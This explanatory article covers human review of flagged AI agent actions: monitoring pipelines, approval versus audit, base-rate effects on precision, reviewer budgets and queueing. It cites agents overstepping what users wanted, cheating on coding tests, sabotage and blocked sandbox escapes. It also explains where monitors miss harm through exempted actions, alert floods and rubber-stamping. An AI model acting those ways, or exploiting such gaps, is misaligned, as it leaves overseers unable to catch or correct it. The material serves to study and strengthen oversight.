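# Human Review of Large Volumes of AI Agent Actions: Limits and Performance

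## How a flagged agent action reaches a human reviewer

Human review of AI agent actions means that people check what AI agents do, before or after the actions take effect. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions, such as running commands or sending messages, with little human direction. Organisations use agents to write software, answer customers and process documents, and some run thousands at once. Nobody can read everything that so many agents do, so automated monitors scan most of it and flag the suspicious parts, and people decide which flags matter.

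*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) describes an agent as a loop in which a language model plans a step, the agent acts through its tools, the model observes the result, and the cycle repeats. The software around the model, known as the harness, turns the model's output into real commands. The harness is a natural place for an organisation to put a checkpoint, because nothing the model proposes happens until the harness carries it out. An action is one step that can change something outside the agent. A trajectory is the full record of a run, including the agent's reasoning, its actions and the results it saw.

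### From the agent to the queue

If a coding agent is asked to free up disk space and its next step is to delete a folder of backups, whether a person hears about it depends first on fixed rules. Coding tools commonly confine an agent to a sandbox, a walled-off area in which it can work freely, and require permission for anything outside. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot from inside OpenAI, which makes the coding agent Codex. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 did not. Under manual approval, each of the 720 would have interrupted a person. OpenAI instead had a second AI agent review them, and it approved 713 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so only three of the 10,000 actions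 led to a question for a person. These ratios depend on the task and the settings.

If the backups are inside the sandbox, the deletion runs without anyone being asked. A monitor, which is an automated system that reads actions or trajectories and marks the suspicious ones, may still detect it. The mark is called a flag, or an "alert" among computer security teams. Monitors often work in stages because thorough checks take too much computing power to run on everything, while simpler ones can. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token (roughly, every word fragment) and pass possible problems to slower automated investigators. The investigators examine the agent's actions, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes roughly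 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described a comparable pipeline in an April 2026 risk update. Claude models read the agents' output, a second stage filters out common kinds of false alarm, and a summarising tool brings the most worrying actions to researchers, who read around 50 trajectories a week. In such a pipeline, no person sees the deleted backups if the filter treats them as routine tidying, and even if the case gets through, a person may first see it as a line in a summary.

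Some flags then wait in a queue, while others trigger a page to staff. When OpenAI's monitor finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the flag is false. A reviewer who remains unsure is therefore expected to pause the activity, whereas in an ordinary queue the agent keeps running while its flag waits to be read.

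### What the reviewer sees and can do

Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, publishes advice for organisations that build agents. Its *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends that a request for review include a description of the action, the agent's reasoning, an assessment of the impact and the history of the run. For the backups, the request would contain the exact command, the agent's stated aim of freeing space, a warning that the deletion is permanent, and the earlier steps, which might show whether the agent looked for another copy. A careful reviewer checks the reasoning against the history, because the reasoning comes from the agent under review.

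A reviewer's simplest options are to allow the action or block it. The agent may still be able to complete the task after a block. Trębacz and colleagues report that in OpenAI's internal use, Codex found an acceptable alternative after more than half of the automated denials. A reviewer can also pause a run to investigate further. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that automatically pauses the session and alerts the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

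Reviewers who lack the knowledge or authority to decide can escalate the case to someone else. AWS also recommends a time limit so that an agent doesn't wait indefinitely. When the limit expires, an unanswered request passes to a second reviewer or falls back to a safe default. If an action has already happened, the remaining option is to undo it, which works only if there is still something to restore. Anthropic expects its investigations to include, where appropriate, reverting the consequences of a harmful action, looking for similar actions elsewhere and reverting those too.

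### Approval before an action, audit after it

A person can review a flagged action before or after it runs. Under approval, the harness holds the command until a person decides. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) calls this an approval gate, which classifies each proposed action and pauses the risky ones for a person to approve or reject, and describes it as the de facto safety response for coding agents. Under audit, the action goes ahead and people examine the record later. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) uses the example of a deleted backup to argue against relying on logs, since the data is gone by the time an operator gets the alert.

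But requiring approval slows the agent, which has to wait while the reviewer considers the request or is away. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) quotes an Anthropic estimate that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Some of that time may be spent waiting for a new instruction after the agent has finished a task, but the figure helps explain why companies want agents to stop less often.

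Audit lets the agent keep working but delays intervention. Pistillo and colleagues divide that delay into the time from action to flag, from flag to review, and from review to remedy. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed, the monitor raised a flag within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company took another 2.5 hours to stop the run. Roughly nine-tenths of the delay therefore came after the review began. This is a single incident that the company chose to publish, but it suggests that faster monitors alone would not have shortened the episode much.

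Organisations can mix the two. AWS suggests three tiers: low-risk, reversible actions run on their own, medium-risk actions run while an operator is notified, and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for explicit approval. Deleting a temporary file would fall in the first tier and deleting backups in the last. The scheme depends on sorting actions correctly beforehand, but the commands for these two deletions look much the same.

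Automatic blocking can also prevent harm without making every risky action wait for a person. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier for test environments that detects attempts to break out or unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. The person then reviews a run that has already stopped, and a false alarm ends a task unnecessarily.

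### One action or a whole trajectory

A permission prompt usually concerns a single action, but some harm is visible only across several actions. An agent might copy a customer database into a project folder to test a script, open the folder to other services so that the test can run, and later publish the project. Each step has an innocent reason, and a person who saw the three requests an hour apart might approve them all. OpenAI argues that when models work for hours, days or weeks, checks on individual actions cannot show what the sequence is leading to.

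Reviewing the whole trajectory restores the context but takes much more reading. A person can judge a familiar command in seconds, whereas a long run may contain hundreds of steps, most of them routine. The choice between reviewing an action and reviewing a trajectory is separate from the choice between approval and audit. For example, OpenAI's session monitor reads the trajectory as it unfolds and can interrupt it midway, while an auditor can pull a single command from last month's log.

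### Why the load grows faster than the staff

In the Codex snapshot, 7.2% of actions would have needed permission under manual approval. At that rate, an agent taking 1,000 actions a day would produce 72 prompts, which one attentive person could probably manage. With ten such agents, the same person would face 720 prompts, or one every 40 seconds through an eight-hour day.

A company with enough computing power can start another agent in moments, but to add a reviewer it has to find someone who understands the systems involved. Pistillo and colleagues cite about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026, and they estimate that people review less than 0.01% of internal agent activity at leading AI companies. They also point out that review teams cannot grow quickly during an incident, when flags are likely to surge. Agents that share a model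 and a set of tools can repeat the same mistake many times before anyone understands the first flag.

Anthropic had a similar problem in related work, vetting the environments in which it trains its models. Automated checks flagged suspect environments for people to judge. Anthropic reports that by spring 2026 defects were appearing faster than it could filter or fix them, and it froze changes to these environments for about a month. It also found that reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false positives.

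Sending reviewers more cases doesn't always improve oversight. *Oversight Has a Capacity* compares a guard that escalates five actions a day with one that escalates five hundred, and argues that the second can produce the worse outcome because routine requests leave reviewers with less attention for a dangerous one. This argument is based on modelling with scored actions, not an experiment with human reviewers, so it shows how the trade-off could work but doesn't establish how many escalations are too many.

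### Measuring what a monitor catches

Every action is either harmful or harmless, and a monitor either flags it or doesn't. That gives four possible outcomes.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | Caught (A) | False alarm (B) |
| **Not flagged** | Missed (C) | Correctly left alone (D) |

Sensitivity is the share of harmful cases that the monitor catches, A / (A + C). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, B / (B + D). Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, A / (A + B). The same measures apply to a human reviewer if a decision to block or escalate counts as a flag. The base rate is the share of all actions that are harmful before any monitoring, (A + C) / (A + B + C + D).

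Developers usually publish figures for sensitivity and the false-positive rate. Trębacz and colleagues report that their reviewing agent denied 90.3% of test cases in which an agent overstepped, for example by weakening security or doing something irreversible. They call this sensitivity "recall". They used artificial cases because OpenAI's real traffic contains too few dangerous ones. Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of ordinary internal traffic. Nearly all of that traffic is presumably harmless, so the false-positive rate is probably also about 1%. These figures aren't enough to calculate the precision, which is the share of flagged actions reaching a reviewer that are real problems, because precision also depends on the base rate.

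Some cells are also harder to fill than others. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that people judge flagged cases to estimate false alarms and read a sample of unflagged cases to estimate misses. A team that reads only flagged cases will learn A and B, which give the monitor's precision. It will not learn C, so it cannot calculate the monitor's sensitivity or tell whether a week without flags means that nothing went wrong or that the monitor missed something.

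A monitor's sensitivity depends on whether it is measured per action or per run. If a monitor misses two harmful actions in a run and flags the third, it has caught only one of the three actions, but it has still caught the run. Measuring sensitivity also requires people to agree on which actions are harmful. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, reviewers who labelled 125 agent actions for risk reached only moderate agreement, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some apparent errors by monitors or reviewers will therefore be disagreements about what counts as harmful.

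### A running example

If an organisation has 1,000 agents that each take 1,000 actions a day, they take a million actions a day in total. If 1 action in 100,000 is harmful, the daily total contains 10 harmful actions (A + C in the table) and 999,990 harmless ones (B + D).

These figures are illustrative, not measurements from a real organisation. The true base rate will vary with the agents' work and with how strictly people define harm. A thousand agents is a small fleet compared with Anthropic's 30,000, and 1,000 actions a day is about one every 86 seconds around the clock. The example also treats harmful actions as separate and equally important, although real ones may come in clusters and some will matter far more than others.

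Each agent in this fleet takes a harmful action about once every 100 days. An engineer who works with a single agent could go months without seeing one and might reasonably conclude that the agent is safe, even though the organisation has ten harmful actions to find each day. If the agents needed permission as often as Codex did in OpenAI's snapshot, the organisation would face 72,000 permission prompts a day.

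Four things limit how many of the ten its reviewers will catch. First, harm is so rare that even a monitor with a low false-positive rate will usually flag many more harmless actions than harmful ones. Second, a fixed staff can read only so many cases, however many arrive. Third, alert fatigue, a decline in the attention people give to alerts after many that were false or unimportant, makes reviewers read less carefully. Fourth, reviewers may rubber-stamp, approving actions without a judgement that could have led to refusal. This is one way that oversight can remain unreliable even with a human overseer present, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) warns about.

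## The base-rate problem: why most flagged actions are harmless

Suppose the monitor for the fleet of 1,000 agents has a sensitivity of 99% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Each day, it flags an average of 9.9 of the 10 harmful actions and about 10,000 of the 999,990 harmless ones. Reviewers therefore receive roughly 10,010 flags a day, of which about 10 point to real harm. This is a precision of about 0.1%, or 999 false alarms in every 1,000 flags, even though the monitor correctly classifies 99% of harmful actions and 99% of harmless ones.

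### From the base rate to precision

Developers can test a monitor on known cases to find the probability that it flags a harmful action. A reviewer needs the monitor's precision, which is the probability that a flagged action is harmful. Bayes' theorem converts the first probability into the second. Let H mean that an action is harmful and F that the monitor flags it.

1. The probability that an action is harmful and gets a flag is the base rate times the sensitivity: P(H) × P(F|H) = 0.00001 × 0.99 = 0.0000099.
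2. The probability that an action is harmless and gets a flag is the harmless share times the false-positive rate: P(not H) × P(F|not H) = 0.99999 × 0.01 = 0.0099999.
3. Every flagged action is either harmful or harmless, so the probability of a flag is the sum: P(F) = 0.0100098.
4. Precision is the harmful part of that sum: P(H|F) = 0.0000099 / 0.0100098, or about 0.1%.

In a single formula:

P(H|F) = P(H) × P(F|H) / [P(H) × P(F|H) + P(not H) × P(F|not H)]

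A flag raises the probability that an action is harmful about a hundredfold, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. But the starting probability is so low that almost all flagged actions are still harmless.

For half the flags to be correct, the monitor would have to flag only 9.9 of the 999,990 harmless actions, the same as the number of harmful actions it flags. That is a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000, or one thousandth of the 1% assumed above. The table keeps the sensitivity at 99% and changes only the false-positive rate.

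| False-positive rate | Harmless actions flagged per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 91% |

Better sensitivity barely improves precision. If the first monitor caught all ten harmful actions, its precision would still be 0.1%, whereas halving its false-positive rate would double its precision.

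### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

Computer security researchers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applies Bayes' theorem to systems that scan computer logs for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy means ignoring how common something is when judging what a test result means. Axelsson's example is a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

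Axelsson then considers a small computer installation with a couple of dozen users and 1,000,000 log records a day. The example assumes two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in 10 records. Treating every 10 records as one event gives 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusive, for a base rate of 2 in 100,000. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, a detector would have a precision of 66% if it caught every intrusion and 58% if it caught 70% of them. If the false-positive rate rose to 1 in 1,000, there would be 100 false alarms a day, and precision would fall to about 2% even if the detector caught every intrusion. Axelsson concludes that the limiting factor is how well a detector suppresses false alarms, because its ability to recognise intrusions affects the result so little.

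The precision a detector needs depends on the person who answers its alarms. Axelsson assumes a single security officer with other duties and requires at least half the alarms to be real. No experiments on intrusion alarms were available, so this requirement is based on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. Axelsson takes these studies to suggest that most operators would already have lost faith in a device that was wrong half the time.

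In a 1999 paper, Axelsson doubted that intrusion detectors could reach the required false-positive rate. The longer version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), compares that rate with published test results. Several detectors had false-positive rates 10 to 1,000 times too high, so only between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 of their alarms would be real. A few came close to the required rate, but some of the tests used simulated traffic, and Axelsson left open whether the results would hold in the field.

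The conclusion concerns precision, the share of alarms that are correct. Sensitivity still determines how many intrusions raise an alarm, and a detector that catches 70% of them misses 30% however precise it is. Axelsson also expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would produce more logs without a matching rise in intrusions. This may not apply to agents, since the same agents produce both the harmful and the routine actions. Doubling the number of agents would plausibly double both, leaving precision unchanged and the review queue twice as long.

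### How rare is harm?

For agents, the argument depends on three premises: harmful actions are rare, monitors flag harmless actions more often than harmful actions occur, and each flag takes reviewer time. If all three hold, reviewers spend most of their time on harmless actions.

The evidence for the first premise is mostly indirect. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which an automated classifier approves or blocks risky actions instead of the user. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Anthropic's test of the classifier on real misbehaviour used only 52 actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic explains that the set is small because the agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone has to capture and label it. The scarcity of examples therefore partly reflects how rarely people notice them,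 and the number can't be used to calculate a base rate.

Milder misconduct is more common. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a test of coding agents on very long tasks, used a language model to help score 1,300 runs for suspicion, from 0 to 1. A score of about 0.3 marks the first step that looks like cheating, such as reading a solution file. A score of 0.85 or more means the submitted work contains a deliberate way around the tests. The number of runs counted as "bad" therefore depends on the cutoff. Tests also give agents a reason to cheat that ordinary office work may not, so cheating rates in tests don't transfer directly to that work.

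A broader definition of harm raises the monitor's precision but makes the serious cases harder to find. If 1 action in 100 counted as harmful, the same monitor would flag 9,900 harmful actions and 9,900 harmless ones, raising precision from 0.1% to 50%. The ten serious cases would then be among 19,800 flags instead of 10,010.

### How often monitors err on harmless actions

A monitor that uses context could have a much lower false-positive rate than 1%. The auto mode classifier reads the user's messages as well as the agent's commands, so it can compare what the agent is doing with what the user asked for. The full system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions. It missed 17% of 52 overreaching actions, but with so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

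In the running example, a monitor with these rates would flag about 4,000 harmless actions a day and catch 8.3 harmful ones, a precision of 0.2%. Its false-positive rate of 0.4% is low by ordinary standards but still 400 times the base rate, so the second premise holds here.

A better monitor might reach a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, but a developer would need a very large test to confirm it. If a monitor raised no false alarms on 10,000 harmless actions, its true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 at the 95% confidence level. Showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 harmless actions with no false alarms, and someone would have to be sure that all of them were harmless.

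An average can also hide the cases that are hardest for monitors. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) examines whether monitors can tell agents that cheat on a task from agents that honestly fail at it. It counts false alarms on honest failures separately, and its main success criterion allows them on up to 20% of those runs. A fleet whose agents often fail would produce far more false alarms than a test on successful runs would predict. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) also concludes that current accuracy would not carry over to settings where sabotage is rarer.

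Organisations can also raise the base rate by exempting low-risk actions from the monitor's checks. Auto mode, for example, lets an agent read files and edit those inside its project without consulting the classifier. Suppose the fleet's monitor checked only the 72,000 actions a day that need permission, and all ten harmful actions were among them. At auto mode's error rates, it would flag about 288 harmless actions and 8.3 harmful ones, a precision of nearly 3%. This estimate is optimistic because a monitor would probably err more often on the riskier actions. The monitor would also miss any harm among the exempt actions, such as the deletion of backups inside the sandbox.

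### What a flag costs

The third premise depends on where the flags go. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. The user has to step in only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic notes that a false alarm then requires only a single retry. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers before any human response, so a flag from an early layer doesn't necessarily take up anyone's time there either.

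False alarms still interrupt the agents' work, and it can be hard to tell how many blocks are false. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto include a block, and treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false-positive rate of 0.4% per action, a session with 26 checked actions would have a 10% chance of at least one block even if the agent did nothing wrong. The Gusto figure could therefore come from a useful classifier or from one that mostly blocks harmless actions.

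Reviewers may take longer on each flag when most flags are false. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) reports an experiment in which 52 volunteers at a university sorted simulated security alarms. Half the alarms were false for one group and 86% for the other. The paper calls this share the "false alarm rate", which differs from the false-positive rate. The 50% group took 15.6 seconds per alarm and the 86% group took 21.4 seconds. The 86% group also escalated many more false alarms, with a median precision of 33% compared with 80% for the 50% group. The share of real alarms caught didn't differ significantly between the groups.

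The fleet's 10,010 daily flags would take about 60 hours to read at 21.4 seconds each. The volunteers read only a short table of login details, so a reviewer who has to work out what an agent was doing would need much longer.

### Severity changes which flags are worth reading

When precision is calculated, a leaked customer database and an overwritten scratch file each count as one harmful action. At 0.1% precision, a reviewer who spends five minutes on each flag works for an average of about 83 hours to find one harmful action. That much work might be worthwhile to find the destruction of a company's main database, but it is not worthwhile to find an overwritten scratch file.

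In Anthropic's account of making auto mode the default, few flagged sessions contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Anthropic took sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged in May and June 2026 and had a model grade each for severity and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant a severity of at least 7 out of 10, the level of deleting rows from a live database. Such harm occurred without an explicit request in 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions and 6.3% of those with manual approval.

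These shares are far above 0.1%, partly because a session contains many actions, any of which could be harmful. Even so, more than nine in ten flagged sessions contained no serious unintended harm. Those sessions were not all harmless, since they could include milder damage or damage the user had asked for.

Sorting by severity can make the base-rate problem worse or better. If only one of the fleet's ten daily harmful actions is serious, the base rate for serious harm is 1 in a million, and a general monitor's precision for it is about 0.01%. But serious harm may be possible in only a few places. If 1,000 actions a day touch live databases and one of them is harmful, a monitor that checks only those actions, with the original 99% sensitivity and 1% false-positive rate, would raise about ten false alarms for each real one, few enough for a team to read them all carefully.

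### One incident may produce several flags

When harmful actions cluster in one run, the incident is much easier to catch than any single action. If a monitor has a 50% chance of catching each harmful action, and its errors are independent, it has a 97% chance of flagging at least one of five. Axelsson raises the related problem of deciding how much data a detector should examine before one can say it has missed an intrusion.

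Even when actions are grouped into runs for review, many harmless runs will contain false alarms. Suppose the fleet's million actions make up 10,000 runs of 100 actions each, and the ten harmful actions fall in two of those runs, five in each. At a 1% false-positive rate per action, 63% of harmless runs will contain at least one flag. A reviewer who opened every flagged run would open about 6,300 a day to find the two with harmful actions.

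Precision is much higher when a run needs more than one flag before it is reviewed. If reviewers open only runs with at least five flags, they see about 34 harmless runs a day and nearly always both harmful ones, which raises precision to about 5%. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* studies waiting-time policies, another compromise between acting on every signal and ignoring them all.

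The 5% figure holds only if false alarms occur at random. In practice, an agent doing legitimate but unusual work, such as moving a database, may set off the same false alarm at every step. Waiting for five flags also misses harm done in a single action, such as deleting the backups.

### Moving the threshold

Many monitors score each action, and the organisation sets the threshold at which an action is flagged. Lowering the threshold catches more harm but also flags more harmless actions. A ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes. It runs from 0% for both, when the monitor flags nothing, to 100% for both, when it flags everything. When harm is rare, only the far left of the curve matters, where the false-positive rate is close to zero. Two monitors can have similar curves overall but differ greatly in that region.

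Auto mode's two stages show how sharply misses can rise when a system reduces wrong blocks. The first stage is a quick check that Anthropic instructs to err towards blocking. On its own, it wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of overreaching ones. Adding a second, more careful check of the flagged actions cut wrong blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

In the running example, the cautious setting would catch 9.3 harmful actions a day and flag about 85,000 harmless ones. The stricter setting would catch 8.3 and flag about 4,000. Catching one more harmful action a day would therefore add about 81,000 flags. If reviewers could read only a fraction of the flags, they would probably catch less harm with the cautious setting. That setting might be tolerable for a few irreversible actions if a flag triggered a retry instead of human review, since an unnecessary retry does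 little harm.

### Correct alerts on permitted behaviour

A monitor sometimes flags a harmless action even when it is working correctly. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21 who worked in seven security operations centres. One interviewee said 99% of their alarms were false positives. The study concludes that most false positives were "benign triggers", alarms that correctly detect something the organisation has a legitimate reason for. For example, one detection tool kept accurately reporting outdated versions of Java at companies that had many of them. The study relied on analysts' accounts and did not count alarms itself.

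A false alarm in the narrower sense is an alarm for an event that never happened. One interviewee's customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, and each sale set off an alarm for an attack on the database, because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data. A better detection rule would fix this. For the Java alarms, the rule already works, so the organisation has to either record an exception or update its software. Recording an exception is risky because an attacker could exploit the behaviour the organisation has decided to ignore.

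People often disagree about which label applies. Alahmadi and colleagues describe outside security firms that report an alarm to a customer, who already knows about the activity and calls it a false positive. Analysts may also lack the information they need to choose a label. One SOC investigated a flood of unusual network traffic that came from a new security tool. Neither the SOC team nor the networking staff at the next desks had been told about the tool.

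Disputes about an agent's action are often about whether the user authorised it. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the auto mode classifier had recognised the dangerous action but wrongly concluded that the user had authorised it. If a user asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change and the agent overwrites the project's shared history, two careful reviewers could agree on the facts and still disagree about whether the request covered that. Deleting backups is equally ambiguous if the user asked the agent to free up space by any means necessary.

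These labels can change a monitor's reported precision without changing its performance. Suppose 9,000 of the fleet's 10,000 harmless flags are correct alerts on permitted behaviour. A developer who counts them as successes can report a precision of 90%, even though only ten of the 10,010 flags mark harmful actions.

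## The audit budget: how many cases a fixed staff can check

An audit budget is the number of cases that the available reviewers can handle in a period:

audit budget = reviewers × productive hours per reviewer / hours per case

The monitor in the running example raises about 10,000 flags a day, nearly all of them on harmless actions. Reading them at five minutes each takes about 830 hours. If a reviewer spends six hours of the working day on flags and the rest on breaks, meetings and handovers, the organisation needs about 140 reviewers. Because agents also run at weekends and each reviewer works five days in seven, the number rises to about 195, before allowing for holidays or sickness.

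Ten reviewers have a combined 60 productive hours a day, enough to check 720 flags, or about 7% of the day's flags. The other 93% get no decision. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research on security alerts, calls this share the uninvestigated rate. If the reviewers pick flags at random, they open an average of 0.7 of the day's ten harmful actions, so they catch fewer than one a day on average even if they recognise every harmful action they open.

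### How long a case takes

The five-minute figure is an assumption, and small changes to it greatly affect how many cases a fixed staff can check. *From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo and colleagues, 2026) models the costs of a security operations centre and allows 10 minutes of work for a low-severity alert, 30 for a medium one and 60 for a high one. A fifth of that time is for triage, the initial check of whether the alert is real and how serious it is, and the rest is for analysis and documentation. These values come from practitioners' judgement, because most industry figures record elapsed time, which includes waiting.

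In their baseline, 208 genuine incidents a day reach people, who spend an average of about 20 minutes on each, including four minutes on triage. Five minutes is therefore plausibly enough to decide whether a flag deserves a closer look, but too short to establish what an agent did and write it up. If every flag took 20 minutes, ten reviewers would check 180 a day, less than 2% of the total. Obvious false alarms would presumably take less time.

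When reviewers choose flags at random, the number of harmful actions they open is the budget times the monitor's precision. Doubling the staff, halving the time per case and doubling the precision all have the same effect, provided that faster reviewers don't miss more. A less sensitive but more precise monitor can therefore be the better choice. At auto mode's error rates, the fleet's monitor would miss more harmful actions but raise only about 4,000 flags a day. Ten reviewers could read 18% of them and would open 1.5 harmful actions a day, twice as many as before.

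### Why waits grow before the staff is fully busy

The budget describes an average day, but flags arrive unevenly, so a reviewer can fall behind despite having enough hours overall. In queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, the arrival rate is the number of flags that come in per hour. The service rate is the number a reviewer can finish per hour, which is 12 at five minutes each. Utilisation is the arrival rate divided by the service rate, so a reviewer who receives nine flags an hour has a utilisation of 75% and is free a quarter of the time.

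If flags arrive at random moments and a single reviewer handles them, the average wait before reading starts is:

wait = ρ / (1 − ρ) × (1 + c²) / 2 × T

Here ρ is the utilisation, T is the average reading time, and c² measures how much reading times vary (their variance divided by the square of their average). *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) applies this standard formula to AI work that people must check. The table assumes a T of five minutes and a c² of 1, which fits a mix of many short cases and a few long ones.

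| Flags per hour | Utilisation | Average wait | Average number waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 5 minutes | 0.5 |
| 9.6 | 80% | 20 minutes | 3 |
| 10.8 | 90% | 45 minutes | 8 |
| 11.4 | 95% | 95 minutes | 18 |
| 11.9 | 99% | 8 hours 15 minutes | 98 |
| 12 or more | 100% or more | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

Raising a reviewer's utilisation from 90% to 99% adds about one flag an hour but makes the wait eleven times as long, because a busy reviewer has little free time to catch up. If an extra hour's worth of flags arrives, a reviewer at 50% utilisation clears it in about two hours, because half of each hour is free. At 95%, only three minutes of each hour are free, so the backlog lasts about 20 hours.

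Uneven reading times lengthen the wait further. Suppose 93% of flags take one minute and 7% take an hour, perhaps because the reviewer must read a whole trajectory. The average is still about five minutes, but at 80% utilisation the wait rises from 20 minutes to more than an hour and a half. Bartolucci and Vivo therefore argue that a tool can cut the average time per task and still slow the queue. In their example, AI drafts reduced the human work per task from 60 minutes to 51, but errors the reviewer missed later required long repairs. The tool lengthened waits unless the team had been more than about 76% busy without it.

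Sharing one queue among several reviewers shortens waits considerably. *SARC* (2026), a proposed design for governing agents, uses the version of the formula for teams. With five-minute cases and 90% utilisation, ten reviewers would start on a flag after an average of about three minutes, compared with 45 for one reviewer. At 99% utilisation, the average wait for the team of ten would rise to 48 minutes. *SARC* also points out that an organisation can't set its escalation rules separately from its staffing, because the rules determine how many requests arrive.

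In the running example, utilisation is nearly 1,400%. If ten reviewers tried to read every flag in order, the backlog would grow by about 9,300 flags a day, and after five days it would hold about 13 weeks of work. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) considers an institution whose review capacity stays fixed while submissions keep growing. Its backlog can stay bounded only if the share of submissions admitted to review falls towards zero. An organisation in this position has to leave most flags unread, raise fewer flags, or slow its agents down. Reid and colleagues suggest slowing the agents when reviewers exceed a set load.

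A long queue may also make reviewers less thorough. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, each minute spent on one case delays every case behind it, so a rational reviewer skips cases that would be worth checking if the queue were shorter. When the model's inputs included more risky cases, the queue became more congested, and the chance of error needed to justify a check rose from about 11% to 33%. The paper doesn't test this prediction on real reviewers.

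### When many agents fail in the same way

The waiting-time formula assumes that flags arrive independently, which is far from true when agents all repeat the same mistake. *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series* (2026), a study of intrusion-detector alerts, argues that surges cause the most damaging failures in security monitoring, rather than the usual rate of alerts.

Suppose the organisation has cut its flags to 648 a day, which keeps ten reviewers 90% busy. A change to a shared tool then makes each of the 1,000 agents raise one extra flag. Reading these 1,000 flags would take 83 hours. The team can read only 72 flags a day beyond its usual load, so it needs about 14 working days to catch up. A harmful action flagged just after the surge waits more than a working day before anyone reads it.

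Reviewers can recover much faster if they recognise the common cause and close all the flags together, but they risk also closing the flag on a harmful action that resembles the others.

### What one company did when its output doubled

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company where the amount of work needing review outgrew what reviewers could handle. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set several hundred engineers the goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests they merged within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague usually reviews before it becomes part of the product. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. To isolate the effect of AI, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after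 they started using AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same.

The company hit its target in the tenth month. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers' main estimate attributes about a 1.5-fold rise to AI use, though the exact size is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt the tools.

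Total volume grew even more, to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The load per reviewer therefore roughly doubled. Pull requests also took more reading, since their median size rose from 35 changed lines to 61.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a comment | 39% | 21% |
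| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Because volume had tripled, people still reviewed more pull requests in total than before. But the median reviewer commented on about three a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. These figures suggest that the additional pull requests got less discussion, but they don't prove that reviewers stopped looking, since a reviewer may read a change carefully and approve it without comment.

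Delays also grew. Among pull requests that received a commented review, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from first commit to completion before the increase, 114 hours at the peak and 73 hours in 2026. Across all pull requests, delays later fell mainly because more of them bypassed detailed human review. According to He and colleagues, the company kept pace this way rather than by reviewing faster.

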